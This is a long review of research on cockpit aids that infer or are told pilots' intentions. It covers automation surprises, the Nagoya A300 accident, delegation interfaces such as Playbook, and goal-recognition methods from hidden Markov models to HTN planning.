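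A crew may also reject only the function that makes mistakes. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which an unreliable drone increased pilots' workload but did not make them distrust the other drones. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this was a single study. If the result holds for cockpit aids, a pilot annoyed by the automatic map could turn it off and keep using the aid's other functions.

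The helicopter pilots had that choice, and all eight left every function on in their full missions. Miller and Hannen concluded that pilots could accept an aid that tracked their intent imperfectly. That conclusion is fair for an aid that makes small mistakes, and it counts directly against the claim that misread intent is enough to make crews reject adaptive aiding. The simulation doesn't show how crews would respond to more serious errors, because a wrong inference could rearrange the screens but not take over a pilot's work.

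### When the computer does what it was told

An automation surprise occurs when the autoflight system surprises the crew by doing something or failing to do something, which can look to them like misread intent. In Woods and Sarter's account, the crew typically doesn't notice when it and the automation start to differ, and finds out only when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, for instance by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

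Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An aid that acts on inferred goals meets the first condition by design, so its designers have to work harder on crew understanding and feedback.

An aid misreads the crew's intent if it starts to support an attack when they mean to fly past, and better inference would fix this. Most autopilots, however, do not infer the crew's goals. If an autopilot climbs because a pilot pressed the wrong button, it has correctly executed a mode that the pilot did not mean to select.

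Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. However, eight pilots engaged the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the eight were experienced with the aircraft.

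The researchers also asked how the pilots would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it, although three remembered when prompted. Only three could name all three ways of leaving the approach mode once the aircraft was following the approach path, and seven could name none. Only five knew when the go-around mode becomes available during a landing. The answers show gaps in knowledge but don't measure how often pilots make such mistakes in flight, and the researchers had chosen situations likely to expose the gaps.

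### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode at about 1,070 feet. The engines gained power and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain told him to disengage the mode, then warned him twice that the aircraft was still in it.

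Thirteen seconds after the mode change, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, but thought that pilot might have wanted help returning to the approach path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots commanded a climb. The first officer, following the captain's instructions, pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

The wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, to which the elevators are attached, to push the nose up. Within about 18 seconds, the stabiliser was close to its limit. The first officer could feel strong resistance in the wheel, but no warning drew the crew's attention to the stabiliser. Airbus had designed a warning sound for this, but removed it for flight on autopilot.

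The stabiliser stayed near its limit after the crew disconnected the autopilots. Automatic stall protection then added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and tried to continue the landing, then apparently decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

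The autopilots were following an explicit command to go around while the crew was trying to land, so they had not misread the crew's behaviour. The commission listed twelve contributing factors, including the design of the lever, unclear manuals, and the crew's coordination and understanding of the automation. The accident shows that a computer can be set to the wrong goal even by the pilot's own input.

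The first officer's continued pushing was strong evidence that the crew did not want to climb. Airbus had already offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot applied enough force to the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. In effect, the modification treats a hard push against the autopilot as evidence that the pilot does not want what the autopilot is doing.

Three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had also left aircraft with the stabiliser badly out of position. Airbus classed the modification as recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines had planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, and had not yet done so on the accident aircraft.

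### What made errors tolerable

The helicopter pilots probably tolerated the mistakes mainly because each one had minor consequences. Being able to correct wrongly inferred tasks easily helped keep those consequences minor. Correction was harder for the Nagoya crew. The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode and said so repeatedly, but neither pilot managed to change it. Telling a crew the computer's goal does little good if they don't know how to correct it.

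Predictability also seems to matter. The helicopter pilots found the displays almost always predictable, and the F-16 test pilots trusted manoeuvres that resembled their own. But predictability is hard to combine with adaptation. Funk and Miller argue that fitting a cockpit to a changing situation raises the pilot's workload if the pilot does it, but if the computer does it, the pilot will sometimes not expect the result, even when it is technically right. They admit that Pilot's Associate, which they had worked on, was somewhat too autonomous.

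Funk and Miller's explanation implies that pilots might reject even an aid that never misread them. They give the example of a driver who mentions to someone that they need milk and decides to stop at a shop. The car's navigation system then tells the driver to turn right. The turn may lead to the shop or to the original destination, and unless the system indicates which, the driver has little reason to trust the instruction. Being able to tell the system about the errand would remove the doubt, but it would take some of the effort that inference was meant to save.

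## Showing the inferred goal or letting the pilot state it, 1998–2015

The milk example came from Funk and Miller, two designers who were criticising their own earlier work. In a paper for a 2001 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, they argued that a cockpit should not adapt on the basis of plan recognition alone. If it does, the computer becomes a "strong but silent" partner that works out what the pilot needs and supplies it without comment. Research on airline crews had already found that people who behave this way make poor crew members.

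Funk and Miller doubted that a fighter pilot in combat would trust a partner, human or machine, that silently handed over the right information, even if it had never been wrong. That seems right, because a pilot who sees only the correct map doesn't know how the computer chose it, and so can't tell when it is about to choose badly. They expected trust to grow if pilots could state their intent, correct the computer and see it respond. Their main evidence was the task display in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which pilots had rated highly.

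### Etiquette

Funk and Miller used the word "etiquette" for the rules that make an aid's behaviour acceptable to the person in charge of it. They point out that bursting into a colleague's meeting with a customer is rude unless the building is on fire. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh a rule of etiquette. The helicopter software already worked this way when it penalised layouts that put information in unexpected places, but people who had not helped to build it could hardly see those penalties. Funk and Miller called them etiquette partly to get other engineers to use them.

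Miller had drafted a tentative list of such rules, which began with these:

- Make many correct moves for every error.
- Make errors very easy to override and correct.
- Know when you are wrong, most simply by letting the user tell you.

The first rule is hard to follow when the goal is rare, because even an accurate program will then produce mostly false alarms. A designer may have to limit the aid to goals that it usually infers correctly. Some errors will remain, and the second rule limits the consequences of each one. The third helps when the computer has produced a plausible but wrong explanation, because a pilot who can see that explanation can reject it.

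These rules came more from experience and argument than from experiments. Dorneich (2012) noted that researchers had done relatively little to test etiquette between people and computers, with most of the work on alarms. *Could you be a little nicer?*, a later experiment on the subject, cites a 2004 study by Raja Parasuraman and Miller for the finding that repeated interruptions can affect trust, workload and overall system performance.

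### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Adaptive automation changes its help automatically, whereas adaptable automation lets the person decide when to change it. Funk and Miller take this distinction from Reinhard Oppermann, who studied software that users could adjust. Oppermann found that people typically used only a small fraction of the available adjustments and put up with a poor setup, apparently because learning and making the adjustments took work. Designers had turned to plan recognition to remove that work.

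An airliner's autopilot is adaptable in this sense. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the example of a crew that steers manually during take-off, gives the automation control of the vertical path in the climb and of everything in the cruise, then takes some control back for the descent. The crew makes each change, so the automation does not have to infer when they want one.

A system can also combine the two approaches. The helicopter's adaptive system had a task display that pilots could also use to enter a task themselves. Miller and several colleagues went further and designed an interface in which the operator always starts by saying what to do.

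### Calling a play

A delegation interface lets the operator state a goal or plan and hand it to the automation. The best-known one is Playbook, which Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) describe for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. Drones of the time reportedly needed four or five controllers each, and DARPA wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

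Playbook's name comes from team sports. A quarterback in American football can set eleven players moving by naming a play, because every player has learned the play and can adapt it to the situation. If there is time, the quarterback can also change the details. In Playbook, the operator and the software share a task model that serves the same purpose. A planning program fills in whatever the operator leaves out, and another program adjusts the plan from moment to moment during the flight.

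The prototype ran on the ground, before a mission. At the start, it offered three plays: interdiction, suppressing enemy air defences, and airfield denial, which means stopping an enemy from using an airfield. An operator who wanted the last of these would go through these steps:

1. Select "Airfield Denial" from the list.
2. Mark four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
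3. Choose the aircraft, or leave the choice to the planner.
4. Press "Finish Plan".

The planner then expands the name into a tree of tasks:

- Airfield denial
  - Ingress, the flight to the target area
    - Take off
    - Fly to one or more locations, either in formation or dispersed
  - Suppress air defences, an optional task before or during the attack
  - Attack the target
  - Egress, the flight out

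The operator could get a workable plan with as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, could open the ingress task, require a particular formation and limit the altitude after take-off. The planner had to follow these choices or report why it couldn't, for example because the target was too far away for the fuel on board. Nobody had to specify the flap setting, since the control software could calculate it a fraction of a second before it was needed.

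Miller and colleagues also imagined a pilot calling plays in flight. The pilot might name an area and tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" it. This takes very little time, but it lets the wingman take any route at any speed, including routes and speeds the pilot would not have chosen.

### The same model in the other direction

Playbook's tree has the same logic as the plan-goal graph in Pilot's Associate. In one of the 2002 examples, a ground attack needs all of its main parts: flying in, attacking and flying out. Suppressing the air defences, if the mission includes it, needs only one of artillery, a decoy or an extra attack. Playbook starts with the purpose and works down to the commands, whereas OPAL, the submarine program, started with a single command and searched upward through links like these for a purpose.

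Working from a stated goal down to actions is easier to justify than inferring the goal from actions. Raising the landing gear fits four plans, so a program that detects only the lever movement has to choose between them. When an operator selects "Airfield Denial", the planner does not have to infer the mission, though it can still pick a method the operator dislikes.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, makes the connection explicit. Playbook's model listed only tasks, and the goals behind them were implicit. Replacing it with a plan-goal graph of the kind Geddes had developed would let the operator state a goal directly. Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a full delegation system should accept (the examples of a staging point and a policy are adapted from his):

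| Instruction | Example | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy this airfield | Achieve it by any available means |
| Plan | Fly an airfield denial mission | Follow the plan, whatever the outcome |
| Something to avoid | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid it |
| Something to include | Use this staging point | Include it |
| Policy | Urgent messages matter more than routine ones | Choose the actions that score best |

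The prototype accepted only plans and things to include, and a plan does not contain the reason for it. If the enemy's aircraft have all left the airfield before the attack, a human wingman would probably ask whether to go on. Automation given only the plan would continue the attack unless it tried to work out the reason, which would again mean inferring intent.

### Tests with robots and drones

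In 2002, Miller and colleagues had not yet tested Playbook with people. The first substantial evidence came from *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call simple plays, steer robots by setting points on a map, or do both.

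In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how much detail people could specify and whether a play applied to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight.

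That last result is a problem for delegation, because supervisors most need help when they are overloaded with eight robots. A likely explanation is that choosing how to give an order takes attention, and people supervising eight robots had none to spare.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory compared adaptive and adaptable automation more directly. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises simulations in which one person supervised several drones, assigned their tasks, changed their routes and examined their pictures. In the adaptive condition, the computer gave more help with the pictures when the person's performance on five kinds of task fell, and less when it rose.

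People performed better with this scheme than with a fixed level of help, and preferred it. But the computer raised its level of help more often than it lowered it. The help improved performance, which made it hard for the person to meet the conditions for reducing that help. The researchers then changed the rule to let the level fall more easily. The new version kept people more involved and still improved speed and accuracy on the pictures.

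These gains might not have come from adapting to the person, since any change in the level of help could have kept people alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 participants. The level of help changed with performance for one group and on a timer for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. The test was small, and the level changed more often in the performance group, so the result does not show that the timer was just as good, but it leaves the benefit of adapting to the person unproven.

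In another experiment, each participant used both the adaptive scheme and an adaptable one, in which they could change the level of help with the pictures at any time. Neither scheme was clearly better overall. With the adaptable scheme, participants were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes, but took slightly longer over the pictures. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept people engaged but also took time.

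None of these experiments shows whether a cockpit aid should infer a pilot's goal or ask for it. The Air Force computer reacted to falling performance without inferring any goal, and the capture-the-flag studies compared ways of giving orders. A direct test would give the same pilots the same aid, once with inferred goals and once with stated ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test from this period.

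### The cost of stating a goal

In 1988, William Rouse, whose work helped to shape Pilot's Associate, made the main argument against relying on stated goals. Inagaki quotes his argument that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it, and that someone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. Rouse concluded that the aid would sometimes have to take the initiative.

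The experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support this. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to hand over a tracking task. But a 1994 study found that this approach might work less well when people's workload could change suddenly. Another study found that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

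A well-designed control can make an order much easier to give. The Air Force laboratory built an interface called FLEX-IT, which let drone operators move between flying by hand and calling plays by voice. Nineteen operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration thought it promising. One of its control modes drew a bendable line, nicknamed the "noodle", ahead of the aircraft on the map. Operators could usually lay out a complex path in under a minute, and the researchers estimated that this took 90% less attention than flying it.

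A minute is still far too long in some emergencies. When an engine fails on the take-off run, the pilot has one or two seconds to understand the alert, decide whether to stop, and start braking if necessary. Above a certain speed, the aircraft should take off anyway. Inagaki found through mathematical analysis that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below that speed, but that the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate. In a later experiment, people made less accurate decisions with better displays alone than when authority could pass between them and the computer.

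Pilots can also state the wrong goal. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the intended rate at a normal approach speed. The Nagoya crew had also selected a go-around by accident.

Even a correct instruction can go out of date. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose height. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, they applied full thrust and tried to climb but left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that the automation could have prevented this by retracting the brakes, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both brakes and full thrust. That would be a simple form of intent inference, in which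 a pilot's latest action overrides an earlier command.

Stating the goal gives the computer a more reliable starting point but doesn't show when the goal has changed. OPAL had the same problem with abandoned plans. Researchers seem not to have measured how often people forget to update a stated goal.

### Inferring a goal and asking for confirmation

A designer can combine the two approaches by having the computer infer a goal, prepare the help and wait for the pilot's approval. Inagaki calls this kind of arrangement "executive logic", in which the machine carries out the steps before a decision and a person makes the decision. The pilot then has to recognise a goal, which is usually quicker than choosing one from a menu.

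The computer can also act unless the pilot objects within a short time. The F-16's ground collision system works roughly this way, taking over if the pilot does not respond to a warning. This suits cases where waiting for an answer could be fatal. It is less suitable for sending a report or changing a route, because a pilot too busy to notice the message approves the action by default.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on its price. Suppose that answering costs the crew q units of effort and that they always answer correctly. With p, B and C standing for the same probability, benefit and cost as in the threshold for acting, asking is better than acting at once if:

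q < (1 − p) × C

It is better than doing nothing if:

q < p × B

The imaginary helicopter program in the previous section was right in 28% of its interventions, and correct help saved 4 units. Suppose the crew loses 1 unit by answering a question. The program should then zoom the map without asking, because a wrong zoom also loses only 1 unit. It should ask before reporting an enemy to headquarters, because a false report loses 36. If the crew is so busy that answering loses 2 units, the program should still zoom the map without asking, but it should neither send the report nor ask about it, because asking is no longer worthwhile.

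The calculation assumes that people consider the question properly, but they may not. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that showing more of an automated adviser's reasoning usually helps people use its advice more accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. A pilot used to correct proposals may start confirming them without reading them.

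People also differ in how much they want to be asked. In the Air Force experiment with adjustable help, strongly extraverted participants tended to let the computer act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose to have it wait for their consent. But when Tatasciore and colleagues let operators decide how much of the automation's reasoning to see, the operators were no more accurate than with a fixed setting.

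A confirmation also has to be brief, or reading it will take as much effort as it was meant to save. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot reduce people's mental workload if they have to follow everything it does and why. Miller proposes letting the delegated task determine what the automation reports. A pilot who has asked a wingman to search a valley needs to know if it can't get there, but doesn't need to know every turn it makes on the way.

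## Newer cockpit methods: gaze, weighted evidence and recognition by planning, 2013–2026

While some designers built ways for pilots to state their goals, others gave the computer more data from which to infer them. Earlier aids had relied mainly on control inputs and the state of the aircraft. McCoy and Boys had wanted to add eye movements in the 1980s, and by the 2010s cameras could track a pilot's gaze in a simulator well enough to try it. Researchers also began to estimate probabilities from recorded flights and to replace lists of known plans with software that generated plans.

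The European A-PiMod project (Applying Pilot Models for Safer Aircraft) took its probabilities from recordings. It aimed to build a virtual crew member that could detect when the pilots' intentions conflicted with what the automation was set to do, as at Nagoya. To infer what the pilots were doing, it used a hidden Markov model, which represents a process whose state nobody can observe directly. The hidden state was the pilot's current task, and the observed events were button presses, knob turns and lever movements.

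The model needs figures for how often each task comes first, how often each task follows each of the others, and how often a pilot doing each task makes each control input. It applies Bayes' rule after every control input, using its previous result to set the new priors.

Six airline crews flew scenarios of about 15 minutes in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig, with the autopilot on. They had to change their route, divert to another airport or abandon an approach. An expert labelled the recordings with eight tasks, such as setting the flaps and changing altitude. One of the eight, "monitor", meant that none of the other seven was under way.

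The researchers had eight usable recordings and kept two for testing. The model's most probable task differed from the expert's label at 0.69% of the data points, or 0.39% excluding the "monitor" periods. ACTIN and GT-CATS had explained about 80% of actions, but A-PiMod's inferences were much easier. A pilot who moves the flap lever is almost certainly setting the flaps, and the researchers attributed the low error rate to such predictable links. Knowing that a pilot is changing altitude also doesn't reveal whether the crew is diverting or going around.

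The model tended to recognise a task slightly after it began. The expert may have had an advantage, because someone watching the recording can see a pilot reach for a control before touching it. The researchers planned to add eye tracking, which might give the model a similar early clue.

### Belief, doubt and ignorance

The Munich university that had developed CASSY and CAMA used gaze much more. Its helicopter simulator simulated missions in which the commander of a two-pilot helicopter also directed several drones. Four cameras tracked each pilot's eyes. Other sensors recorded button presses, screen touches and flight control movements. Microphones detected when a pilot was speaking, but not what the pilot said.

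Gaze tracking is imprecise, so the software treated each glance as a blurred spot and calculated how much of the spot fell on each object on the screen. A glance at the center of the airspeed indicator therefore counted more than one near its edge.

The Munich group combined such evidence using a simplified version of Dempster–Shafer theory. For each task, the program expresses the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the pilot is doing the task, doubt, and ignorance. If the cameras lose track of the pilot's eyes, the gaze evidence counts entirely as ignorance and favours neither belief nor doubt. A Bayesian program can also leave out a missing observation, but a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

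This example, with invented numbers, shows the evidence that a pilot is changing a radio frequency:

| Evidence | Belief | Doubt | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot looks at the radio page | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The pilot presses a key beside it | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The phase of flight makes a change unlikely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three combined | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

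When two pieces of evidence agree, the program multiplies their ignorance values (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20) and assigns the rest to belief. When they conflict, it discards the contradictory part (0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40) and scales up what remains. It counts a task as part of the pilot's current activity once belief in that task has stayed above 0.5 for long enough, and several tasks can qualify at once.

Evidence also decays with a half-life, and the weight it loses is treated as ignorance. An old press of the gear lever therefore stops counting, whereas under Lumière's method it would eventually count against a go-around.

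Like the simple Bayesian update, this method can count the same evidence twice, since a pilot who presses a key has usually just looked at it.

By 2017 the group had described 226 tasks. The program tried to recognise 85 of them directly, using an average of 8.6 pieces of evidence for each. The whole process took 40 to 80 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, but engineers still had to specify by hand which observations counted for or against each task.

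### An associate that could take over tasks

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe the associate system that the group built on this recogniser. The system estimated workload from the tasks it had inferred. Its model gave each task eight numbers for its demands on the pilot, such as taking in spatial information, listening to speech or using the hands. The system combined the numbers for all the tasks the pilot was doing at once and allowed for conflicts between them, since two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a listening task do.

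This method can show both that a pilot is overloaded and why. However, an error in recognising the tasks carries over into the workload estimate.

The associate broke the mission plan down into small tasks and checked them off as the pilots did them. It also projected the remaining tasks forward to predict when too many would coincide. It considered helping when a planned task was overdue, when it predicted a workload peak, or when something unexpected happened, such as a system failure. Its basic rule was to leave the crew alone for as long as possible, and its help came in stages:

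1. If the crew was not dealing with the problem but had the capacity to, a message directed their attention to it.
2. If the extra task would overload them, the associate made it simpler, for example by offering a solution that a pilot could accept with one button or by having the mission planner do more of the work.
3. If they could not cope and the risk was high, the associate did the task itself. A synthetic voice announced this, and the task appeared in a list on the display.

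The third stage fits the threshold formula for acting on an inferred goal, because a correct takeover has a very large benefit when doing nothing could mean losing the helicopter.

In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot flying had not done the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the equipment that protects the helicopter from enemy weapons. From the pilot's gaze and control movements, the associate inferred that the pilot was flying a difficult take-off while trying to find the helicopter's position on the map. It completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated it 6 out of 7 for support and 5 out of 7 for how clear it was what kind of help it was giving.

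Military helicopter pilots reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The kind of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood what kind of help it was | 78% |
| The associate did not help enough | 14% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |

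In its 1998 simulation, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate could rearrange the screens but not take over a task. The Munich associate could take over tasks, and crews still judged most of its interventions useful. But Brand and Schulte do not give separate ratings for each stage, so the high scores may come mainly from messages and simplified tasks. The pilots also rated only occasions when the associate had intervened, so the ratings leave out any occasion when it failed to notice that they needed help.

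Brand and Schulte describe the trial as exploratory and do not state how many pilots took part. They report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. That may be right, but no crew flew without the associate for comparison, so we can't know how often the crew would have remembered the gear in time, or whether having the associate had made them less careful.

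They also don't report how often the associate recognised the pilots' tasks correctly. The group studied task recognition separately in *Full-Mission Human-in-the-Loop Experiments to Evaluate an Automatic Activity Determination System* (2019).

The associate observed in great detail what the pilots were doing, but like CATS, it did not infer their goal. It took the goal from the mission plan, so it might lower the gear during a deliberate belly landing unless someone updated the plan.

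### From glances to a larger task

Eye tracking also created a new difficulty, because a pilot supervising drones looks rapidly from one thing to another and the recogniser recorded each change of attention as a change of task. Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2023), in *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots*, give an example from a fast-jet simulator in which the pilot was using a drone to identify an anti-aircraft missile site. An expert would call this a single task, but the recogniser recorded several small ones, such as starting the drone's video.

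The researchers tried to group the fragments with k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups by how close together they are. Eleven people with experience of video games, flight simulators or flying took part. They were not professional pilots and averaged about four hours of real flying. Each flew six missions of about five minutes. Afterwards they watched a replay and marked on a timeline what they had been doing. The researchers compared these labels with the computer's groups.

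When Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte arranged the small tasks according to their own model of the job before clustering, the groups scored 9.4 out of 10 for agreement with the participants' timelines. The score fell to 6.8 when an algorithm arranged the tasks by how often they occurred together. Both scores came from comparing the charts by eye. The method did best on long tasks, such as flying to the target area, but it often merged short tasks or failed to separate those a pilot was doing at the same time. Clustering also needs finished tasks to sort, so it could not have helped a pilot in real time. The researchers concluded that the method was unsuitable for an adaptive aid.

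In a separate concept paper, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2023) proposed using conditional random fields. These models label each observation in a sequence using the observations around it, so a brief look at the map between two drone commands could count as part of directing the drone. The method would suit the problem better, but the group was still developing the prototype.

### Recognition by planning

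All the methods above depend on tasks that engineers have defined in advance. Around 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed replacing the stored library of plans with a planner. The designer gives the planner a list of possible goals and specifies when someone can take each action, what the action changes and what it costs. The planner can then find plans that nobody wrote down.

To judge whether someone is pursuing a particular goal, the program asks how well their actions fit an efficient way of reaching it. It finds the cheapest plan for the goal that fits the observed actions, and the cheapest plan for the same goal that does not. D is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second. A negative D means that the actions belong to the best way of reaching the goal, and a positive D means that they are a detour. The probability of the observations O, given the goal G, is:

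P(O|G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(bD))

The number b sets how strictly the program assumes that people minimise cost. If b is zero, the observations don't change the probability of any goal, and if it is large, even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal.

Suppose a pilot has turned east and could be heading for either of two airfields. The costs here are invented and could stand for fuel or time, and b is 1:

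| | Airfield A | Airfield B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that includes the turn | 10 | 9 |
| Cheapest plan without the turn | 12 | 8 |
| D | −2 | +1 |
| Probability of the turn, given this goal | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the goal, with equal priors | 77% | 23% |

Airfield B is closer, but the turn lengthens the trip to B and shortens the trip to A, so A is the better explanation. The result still depends on the priors and on b. If B is the pilot's home base and starts out four times as likely as A, the probability of A falls to 45%. With equal priors and b set to 3, it rises to 95%.

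This approach has an advantage in an emergency. If an engine fails, the planner recalculates the costs and rules out any airfield the aircraft can no longer reach, so the designer does not need a separate set of plans for flying with less power. The planner could also recognise a landing on a highway, which was missing from Rouse and Hammer's graph, if its map shows the highway and its list of goals allows for landing there.

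However, the program's costs have to match the pilot's own. A pilot who turns to avoid a storm that is missing from the computer's weather data will seem to be heading somewhere else. So will a pilot who turns the wrong way by mistake, because the formula does not account for errors separately. The method can also be slow because the program has to solve two planning problems for each possible goal. With ten airfields, that means 20 each time the pilot does something new.

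### Bringing back the hierarchy

Pilots learn many procedures as fixed groups of steps, which a simple list of actions and costs does not capture. In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues noted that the planning models used for recognition until then were limited in what they could express, and extended recognition by planning to hierarchical task networks (HTNs). In an HTN, large tasks break down into smaller ones until only actions remain. For example, "land the aircraft" might consist of preparing to land, which includes reducing the throttle and lowering the flaps, and carrying out the landing.

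A hierarchical recogniser treats the observed actions as the beginning of a plan and searches for a large task that the pilot could complete by continuing it. For example, reducing the throttle and lowering the flaps fits a plan to land but not a plan to take off.

HTNs partly bring back the plan library, because an expert has to write down how each task breaks into smaller ones, as with the plan-goal graph of the 1980s. But with HTNs, a general-purpose planner searches the network and can combine the pieces in sequences that nobody listed. The same network can also generate instructions for the pilot, much as Playbook used one task model to turn orders into actions.

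A research group in Munich used this method in FRICO, an assistant for people flying ultralight aircraft alone. These pilots often have less training than professionals, and no one else is in the cockpit to catch their mistakes. Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam (2023) describe a version built around a commercial flight simulator. One module used Dempster–Shafer theory to combine gaze and control inputs and identify the pilot's actions. Another passed those actions to an HTN planner, which returned the shortest plan that explained them. A third could generate instructions, or a flight path that took account of weather, fuel level and any damage to the aircraft.

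Choosing the shortest plan resembles Kautz's rule of preferring the fewest activities, and like that rule it ignores how likely each plan is.

In *Emergency in the Air*, a set of slides on FRICO, Kiam, Jamakatel and Schulte state that if we know the first actions in a plan, we know the pilot's intention, but that the computer can observe those actions only partially. They are right about partial observation, but the first actions reveal the intention only once the pilot has done enough to rule out the other plans that begin the same way.

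Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation*, dealt with the uncertain observations by attaching a degree of belief to each recognised plan. They tested the recogniser on data from people flying in a simulator, which is better evidence than a test on computer-generated actions because real people pause, look away and do things out of order. They concluded that it identified what the pilot was doing reliably enough for the assistant to use, and fast enough to run in real time. The reliability needed depends on what the assistant does with the result.

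In FRICO's next published test, reported in *Generation and Communication of Strategic Plans at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Jamakatel and Kiam, 2024), five participants took off, landed, and responded to an engine fire and an electrical fire in a simulator. FRICO's display showed the main steps, and participants could tap a step to see how to do it. They rated the plan's helpfulness at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The planner produced each set of instructions within 10 milliseconds.

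The researchers chose the task for each flight, so FRICO did not need to infer the participant's goal. The test therefore shows that the instructions were quick and easy to use once the system had the right goal. By 2024 FRICO could also get information about the situation by talking with the pilot, so its designers were no longer relying on inference alone.

### When the crew is uncertain too

The planning methods described so far assume that the pilot knows the situation and acts on it. A military crew often doesn't know the situation, and may act mainly to learn more. Suppose a crew sends a drone to look at a valley before deciding which way to fly. A simple planner would treat this as a waste of time whichever route the crew prefers, because it brings the helicopter no closer to its destination.

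*Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, also from Munich, can account for such actions because it models the mission as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the true state of the world is uncertain, so the planner uses the probability of each possible state. Observations change those probabilities, which lets the planner assign a value to information. Sending the drone is worthwhile if what it finds could change the crew's choice of route.

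The group wanted this method to solve its earlier cockpit associate's problem with outdated plans. The new system would work out which goal and plan best explained the crew's current actions, rather than comparing those actions with the plan made before take-off. This makes the calculation harder, because the planner must account for what the crew might learn as well as what they might do. The method also requires an estimate of what the crew believes about the situation.

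In 2023 this was still a concept, and the group had not yet built its functions or tested them with pilots. Künzel and Schulte (2024), in *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, continued the work for tactical helicopter missions.

### A language model in the cockpit

Large language models offered another way to avoid writing every rule by hand, since they can use manuals and instructions written in ordinary language. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to guide pilots through preflight checks in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. The model, Microsoft's PHI-3, was small enough to run on a local graphics processor.

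The system inferred the pilot's mental workload. It did not have to infer the pilot's goal, because everyone was working through the same checklist of nine procedures. Sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software then classified the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or at the best level.

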